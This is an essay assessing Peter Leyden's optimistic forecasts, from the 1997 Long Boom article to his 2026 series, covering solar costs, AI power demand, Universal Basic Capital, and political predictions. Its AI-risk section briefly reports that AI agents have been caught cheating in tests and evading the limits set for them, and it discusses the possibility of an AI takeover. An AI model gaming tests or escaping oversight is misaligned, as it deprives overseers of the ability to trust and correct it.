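The fall in solar prices is the best-supported part of Leyden's case for clean energy. Electricity from new solar plants became 88% cheaper between 2009 and 2024. He adds a rule of thumb that each doubling of the number of panels produced lowers their cost by about 20%. At that rate, halving the cost takes about three doublings, an eightfold increase, and each doubling requires more panels than the last. Panels are also only part of the cost of reliable power. Leyden says that lighting his house and driving his electric car cost him "zero", but that figure excludes what he has already paid for the panels and the battery.

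His forecast includes energy sources besides solar. In 2022 he expected some use of fossil fuels to continue indefinitely. By 2025 he wanted new kinds of nuclear reactor to supply cars and data centres when there is too little sun and wind, and he noted that start-ups hoped to sell fusion power in the 2030s. He writes that laboratories already get more energy out of fusion than they need to trigger it, but that comparison counts only the laser light that reaches the fuel. In the first successful experiment, in 2022, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid and the fuel released about 3 megajoules.

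Cheap energy would probably add less to growth than Leyden implies. Americans spend roughly 6% of GDP on energy, so by Jones's reasoning even free energy would directly raise output by only a few per cent. Cheap clean energy matters more for limiting climate damage and for keeping electricity from becoming a bottleneck for AI.

China is furthest ahead in clean energy. Leyden's *The China Factor in The Great Progression of the Next 25 Years* reports that in 2024 the country installed 277 gigawatts of solar capacity, half of what was installed worldwide, along with about 60% of the world's new wind power, and built 70% of its electric cars. China has since become the first country with more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar, almost double Europe and America combined, according to The Week's *China’s green revolution and what it means for the world*. Tooze's *Chartbook 414* notes that Chinese factories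 can make 50% more panels than the world is thought to need on a path to net-zero emissions. Yet China still gets about 60% of its electricity from coal, as Leyden acknowledges.

Leyden concludes that America should "basically cede" clean technology to China, buy the products and concentrate on AI, while keeping a plan to build its own industry if necessary. The backup plan conflicts somewhat with his rule of thumb, because panel makers learn to cut costs by making panels, and an industry held in reserve would not learn much. America has also shown little interest in buying Chinese clean technology. In 2024 the Biden administration set tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric cars and 50% on Chinese solar cells. Under Donald Trump the government has ordered major cuts to climate research and dismissed green technology as wasteful, according to *Trump Cedes the Energy Future to China*, a strongly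 critical analysis. America is ceding the industry, as Leyden advised, but without the cheap imports that were supposed to make this worthwhile.

AI needs more electricity. Wachter and Wachter list commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to use 7 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's chips, due to start operating in 2027. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 61 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.4% of American electricity. An American solar farm averages about a quarter of its maximum output, so supplying these two customers would take about 28 gigawatts of panels, plus storage. China installed that much solar capacity every five weeks in 2024. Solar power could meet the demand if America built at anything like that speed. Where it doesn't, companies turn to gas to get power quickly.

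For now, AI seems more likely to slow the shift to clean energy than to speed it. The study that surveys TFP estimates also models AI's effects on growth and automation, and concludes, as its title states, that AI worsens climate change. Faster growth raises energy demand, so a larger boom would need more clean power just to keep emissions level. Rich customers could later reverse this by paying for new reactors and batteries, but Leyden doesn't estimate when.

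Bioengineering contributes least to the boom before 2050. Leyden cites the fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome, from $100 million around 2000 to less than $1,000 by 2020, and the roughly 200 million protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. He hopes that cheap sequencing, gene editing and AI doctors will make American healthcare affordable. But sequencing is a tiny part of the medical bill, and new treatments still need slow trials in people. The benefits also may not show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that decades of extra healthy life could matter more to people than any effect AI has on growth.

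### Jobs and Universal Basic Capital

In 2022 Leyden expected America to run short of workers. In the 2026 productivity essay he expects AI to disrupt many careers, and he warns of a backlash if the wealth is distributed as it has been for the past 40 years. He sees little damage so far. In 2025, he writes, software companies hired slightly fewer graduates and laid some people off, but mostly used the extra productivity to grow.

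The change affects his wage forecast, because $267,000 is believable if workers are scarce and employers have to share productivity gains with them, but employers don't have to do so if machines can do the work. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Such a fall would shrink the labour force by about 0.5% a year relative to the adult population. If that population grows at the same rate, the fall would cancel the labour force growth that Leyden assumes. The economists also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the nation's wealth, up from 71% in 2025.

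Leyden's answer is Universal Basic Capital, which would give every citizen a share of productive capital and the income from it. It would spread ownership before wealth is earned, whereas ordinary welfare relies on taxing wealth afterward. He argues that the public has a claim because taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and the models were trained on text that everybody wrote. AI companies, perhaps only those above a certain size, would hand over some of their stock or pay a tax. The stock or tax revenue could go to the federal government, a sovereign wealth fund or individual accounts.

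Leyden gives no figures, so the following is a rough estimate. American GDP is about $31.5 trillion, and roughly a third of it is income from capital. If citizens together owned a tenth of all that capital, each of 270 million adults would receive about $3,900 a year, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. GDP growth of 4.5% a year would raise this to around $10,000 by 2050. The money would help, but it would not replace a lost salary of $100,000, and the payments would be smallest in the early years, when Leyden expects the disruption to be hardest.

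Of six policies in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists most favoured retraining, which 72% supported, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. The survey did not cover Leyden's own proposal, Universal Basic Capital, but he is more hopeful about it than the economists were about retraining. He says Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology leaders are open to something like it, and he predicts that the government will reach a deal with them. He also admits their first offers may be too small, and that some billionaires are already threatening to leave California over a modest wealth tax.

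## How did his 1997 forecast turn out, and what does the new one leave out?

Leyden's prediction of a deal with the technology industry is a political forecast. He asks readers to trust his forecasts partly because, he says, The Long Boom came true. Many of The Long Boom's claims included a number or a date, so anyone can check them.

### Scoring The Long Boom

Schwartz and Leyden wrote in 1997 that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6% a year. In their 1999 book with Hyatt, they assumed "sustainable growth rates of between 4% and 6%", according to Knowledge at Wharton. The table compares these and other forecasts with what happened.

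| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| World growth reaches 6% a year by 2005 | About 3% a year on average from 1998 to 2019, and below 6% in every one of those years |
| American growth near 4% a year | About 4.5% a year from 1997 to 2000, then about 2% a year to 2019 |
| Most new cars run on hydrogen by 2020 | Fewer than one in a thousand did |
| Russia has a solid economy from about 2005 | Fast growth until 2008, then near-stagnation, and war against Ukraine from 2014 |
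| China grows and becomes more democratic | It grew enormously and stayed a one-party state |
| The internet spreads around the world | About 60% of people were online by 2020 |
| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel did so in 2005 |
| People land on Mars by 2020 | Nobody has gone |

The growth figures matter most because Leyden made growth the test. He defended the forecast in *"The Long Boom" is back!* (2002), a Salon interview given after the dotcom crash and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said the long boom meant "sustained growth at high rates" in both the American and the world economy, and that the stock market was only a symptom. By that definition, America's boom ended about three years after the article came out. By 2019 the American economy was about 1.7 times its 1997 size, whereas growth of 4% a year would have made it almost 2.4 times as large.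 The world economy roughly doubled over the same years. At 6% a year, it would have grown to 3.6 times its size.

In his 2026 productivity essay, Leyden puts American growth in recent decades at roughly 2% a year and describes 2007 to 2019 as a tough time that left many people dissatisfied. Those years make up about half of the period between his 1997 article and 2020. It is hard to see how they can be both the stagnation he expects AI to end and the second half of a long boom.

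Leyden's own assessment in the 2022 essay, which Dave Karpf quotes at length in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, is much more favorable. Leyden wrote that the forecast's "broad-stroke through lines" had come true by 2020. The number of people online had risen from 25 million to 4 billion, Apple had gone from near-bankruptcy to a trillion-dollar valuation, China's GDP had grown from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and the Dow Jones share index had climbed from 5,000 to 30,000. He conceded that he and Schwartz had expected a Mars landing and more progress on climate change.

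The forecast was right about the internet and China, although Leyden's claim that China lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty needs a correction. The World Bank's figure of that size covers four decades from the late 1970s, so much of that reduction came before 1997. The share index is weaker evidence, because Leyden called the market a symptom after prices crashed but counted it as a second long boom once they recovered. Dunn attributes the ten-year rise in shares from March 2009 to central banks, which created more than $10 trillion in new money, rather than to technology. His case is strongest for Britain, where productivity growth fell over the same period. In America, technology companies' profits explain more of the rise.

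Critics have been unfair to the article in places too. Karpf lists, among the predictions that are painful to read now, one that American tax revenue would swell by about 2000 and solve the deficit problem. That happened: the federal government ran a surplus from 1998 to 2001, before tax cuts, a recession and two wars brought the deficit back. The forecast for Russia also looked reasonable in 2005, when the economy was growing by about 6% a year on the back of high oil prices. Schwartz and Leyden went wrong in adding that there would be "few reasons to fear a retrenchment". The Russian state was already breaking up Yukos, the country's largest private oil company. (Dunn errs in the other direction when he credits the authors with foreseeing videophones around 2005 because the iPhone came out in 2007. The first iPhone could not make video calls.)

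Most of the failures concern what governments and voters would do. Dunn notes that the forecast had Britain joining the euro in the early 2000s and America welcoming immigrants with open arms. The main exception is hydrogen, where the mistake was about technology. As late as 2002, Leyden told Salon that a shift to fuel cells was almost conventional wisdom, even among carmakers. His energy forecast has better support now, because solar panels and batteries are already cheap and sell in huge numbers, which was never true of fuel cells. Other claims from the 1990s are too vague to score. Hachette Book Group summarises the 1999 book as expecting "widespread adoption of alternative energy sources" by 2020, and a supporter and a critic could each find figures to back their view.

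### The ten spoilers

Next to the 1997 article, *Wired* printed a list of ten "scenario spoilers", events that could cut the boom short. Screenshots of it spread on Twitter in November 2021, with readers calling it "scary accurate", and Snopes, in *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*, confirmed that it was genuine. The ten were:

- a new cold war between America and China
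- new technologies that fail to raise productivity
- a Russia run by kleptocrats or hostile nationalists
- a breakdown of European integration
- climate change that disrupts the food supply
- a major rise in crime and terrorism
- a wave of cancer caused by pollution
- soaring energy prices
- an uncontrollable plague
- a social and cultural backlash against progress

Leyden wrote in 2022 that all ten of these had appeared "in some form", and found it remarkable that they had not stopped the larger story. Karpf agrees that basically all of them happened. Andrew Curry, a British futurist whose reply The Good Men Project republished, counts about half, perhaps more.

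The counts differ because Schwartz and Leyden described most of the spoilers as catastrophes. Their plague would kill more than 200 million people, while the World Health Organization estimates that covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Oil reached a record price in 2008, but their energy spoiler also required alternatives to fail, and solar power succeeded. The European Union lost Britain after gaining 13 other members. No wave of pollution-related cancer overwhelmed the hospitals.

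Most of the spoilers did not occur if they are read strictly, so the boom's survival is weak evidence that it was sturdy. If they are read loosely enough to have occurred, growth still fell far short of the forecast, and some of them, such as the failure of new technology to raise productivity for long, may be the reason. By saying that the spoilers occurred "in some form", Leyden can count them loosely and still overlook the shortfall when he judges the boom.

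Karpf's complaint is about method. He cites the writer Dan Davies's remark that people who make no predictions never know what to be surprised by, and adds that anyone who retrofits old predictions to make them right will "never learn a single damn thing". He also objects that Schwartz and Leyden mentioned the spoilers in passing, without saying how likely they were or how to prevent them. Without some idea of the odds, a reader of the 1997 list could not tell whether the boom was the most likely future or an unlikely one. For example, if each of ten independent spoilers has a one-in-five chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each has a one-in-twenty chance, it is about 60%.

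Curry, a futurist himself, objects that Schwartz and Leyden turned their scenario into a prediction by publishing it alone. Futurists normally write three or four scenarios to cover a range of different futures, and in a proper set several of the spoilers would have shaped scenarios of their own. Karpf makes the same point less politely, calling this kind of scenario a prediction in a "fake mustache and jaunty hat".

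Schwartz and Leyden did say in 1997 that the boom was one possible future and that the real one could turn out very differently. They wanted to inspire people, because they thought people become short-sighted and mean-spirited when they expect the worst. This defence has some merit. Few people outside corporate planning departments will read four balanced scenarios, while one vivid story can reach a large public and perhaps change what some of them try to build. In 2022 Schwartz still expected the "great arc of human progress" to continue, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022).

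But Leyden cannot defend The Long Boom as an attempt to inspire people and also cite it as a track record. If the aim was to inspire, he gets no credit as a forecaster for being right about the spread of the internet, just as he gets no blame for being wrong about Russia. He would instead need to show that the article changed what people did, and evidence of that is much harder to find.

Leyden has changed his mind on one large matter, though Karpf implies that he has learned nothing. The 1997 formula for benefiting everyone was to deregulate, privatise, welcome foreign investment and cut deficits. Karpf argues that this kind of optimism distracted people from tax policy while a handful of monopolists took the gains, and Curry says that business futurism as a whole had "no critique of power". In the 2026 essay, Leyden asks whether anyone needs more than $1 billion, and whether America should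 limit inheritances and the use of private wealth in elections. These ideas, along with Universal Basic Capital, differ greatly from the 1997 formula. However, he presents them as a response to AI and a new Gilded Age, and does not describe them as a lesson from a forecast that went wrong.

### A political forecast that failed

The 2022 essay came with ten new spoilers. Karpf names five of them: the failure of liberal democracies, a "quasi civil war", the explosion of a nuclear bomb, desperate oil states and a hot war with China. Leyden had already called a nuclear attack on an American city the greatest danger to the first boom in 2002. He cited an estimate by the defence analyst John Arquilla of a one-in-four chance that a weapon of mass destruction would go off in the country within a decade, but none did.

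In the same essay, Leyden wrote that the political era from Ronald Reagan to Donald Trump had ended in 2020 and that the United States had tipped toward progressivism. He called this the "most dispassionate and realistic analysis" available. Karpf writes that he had to take a walk to calm down after reading it. Democrats did better than most people expected in the midterm elections that November, which gave the claim some support. Two years later, Trump won the presidency again, with more votes than his opponent, and Republicans took both houses of Congress.

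Leyden has since fitted that defeat into his story by describing Trump as a wrecking ball, so a result that contradicted his 2022 forecast became a step toward fulfilling it. He may be right that Trump's second term will discredit the Republicans, since American voters often punish the party in power. But swings of that kind happen every few elections, so the next one to the left would not by itself be the realignment Leyden forecasts.

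Leyden's prediction of a lasting 60–40 majority is specific enough to test, but such a majority would have no precedent in modern American politics. Only four presidential candidates have won more than 60% of the popular vote: Warren Harding in 1920, Franklin Roosevelt in 1936, Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972. Neither party has done it twice in a row. The closest either has come to 40 years of dominance is the Democrats' control of the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995, but Republicans won six of the ten presidential elections in that period.

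A reader raised a related problem in a comment on the 2026 essay. Most of the reforms Leyden admires from the last reinvention were Roosevelt's, and the reader listed what came with them: four terms as president, an attempt to pack the Supreme Court, the internment of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans, and accusations from his own party that he threatened democracy. The reader doubted that The Great Progression would be less controversial. Leyden lists a quasi civil war among the things that might interrupt the reinvention, but the 1860s and the 1930s suggest that the attempt at reinvention could itself cause the conflict.

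### AI risk

Leyden accepts that people have legitimate concerns about AI, but he leaves them to others and concentrates on the positive story. He sets aside the worst case, in which AI reaches superintelligence and escapes human control, because he thinks people adopt new tools too slowly for that to happen by 2050. He doubts the most extreme growth figures for the same reason.

This argument is good for hospitals, law firms and government offices but weak for superintelligence. Slow adoption limits how quickly AI changes the economy, but not how capable the best systems become, because a company that builds AI can improve it without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Such companies have adopted AI very quickly themselves. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on its own model, Claude, for coding and research. People still supervise that work, and nobody knows how far such research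 can speed itself up, so Leyden's date may hold, though slow adoption elsewhere would not be the main reason.

Systems well short of superintelligence can also escape human control for a while. Researchers have caught AI agents cheating in tests and evading the limits set for them. Some experts fear that AI could take over altogether. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, put the probability of a takeover at 22%, though others think the danger much smaller. A takeover before 2050 would cut The Great Progression short, however slowly businesses had adopted AI.

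There is a reasonable case for Leyden describing a good outcome and leaving AI safety to others. He is a journalist and convener with no special knowledge of how to make AI safe, and many people with that knowledge already work on it. Far fewer try to describe a good outcome in detail, and governments need some idea of one to decide which uses of AI to encourage. He has also included discussion of the risks at his San Francisco events. One commenter on the 2026 essay called it "certainly better than doomerism".

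The same commenter, however, asked how anyone would stop criminals who are also ten times as productive. The arrangement is weak because the benefits and the dangers come from the same abilities. An AI that can do most of a scientist's work can do it for a terrorist, and an AI that can run a company unsupervised may be hard to stop. If governments require long tests before each release, the boom will come later, and if they don't, an accident could produce the backlash that Leyden fears. He could leave all this to specialists if he only wanted to inspire, but he also offers growth rates, a timetable and a political programme, which all depend on how the risks turn out.

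Some of the neglected problems are less dramatic. Karpf, who is not worried about an AI apocalypse, expects a few big companies to take the money out of journalism and fill the internet with rubbish. He wants new institutions and regulations rather than optimism or pessimism. Socrates pointed out that Denmark and Norway, which brought digital devices into classrooms early, are now taking them out. This suggests that schools could also adopt AI tutors, dislike the results and change course, a possibility that a smoothly rising adoption curve leaves out. It does not show that AI tutors will fail, since a tutor that answers a pupil's questions differs a good deal from a tablet.

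### How readers have received the new series

The new forecast has so far had less impact than the old one, though Leyden's newsletter had more than 17,000 subscribers by July 2026, a respectable audience for one writer's long essays. Karpf, who assigns The Long Boom to his students every semester, took pages of notes on the 2022 essay but at first decided that it did not merit a full reply, partly because it had drawn much less attention.

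Sympathetic readers tend to accept the technology and worry about who will benefit. In *The Age of AI, Clean Energy & Bioengineering*, a blog post about one of Leyden's lectures, Hooper (2025) imagines a pupil in rural Kenya who learns mathematics in Swahili from an AI tutor under a solar lamp, while her parents grow gene-edited crops that survive drought. He writes that each of these technologies exists, but patents and paywalls may keep them from her. He also asks who will control the lithium and cobalt mines, and fears that digital democracy could decay into "surveillance populism". Hooper still thinks Leyden is right that a new civilisation is coming. Socrates hopes that Leyden is right but fears that he is not.

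The harshest critics have mostly written about Leyden's older work. Dunn wrote about The Long Boom two months before the 2022 essay appeared, and Karpf and Curry wrote well before the Substack series began, so none of them discusses Universal Basic Capital or his argument that AI is the main cause of the boom. Reviewers have not yet published verdicts on Leyden's book, which goes on sale in four months.
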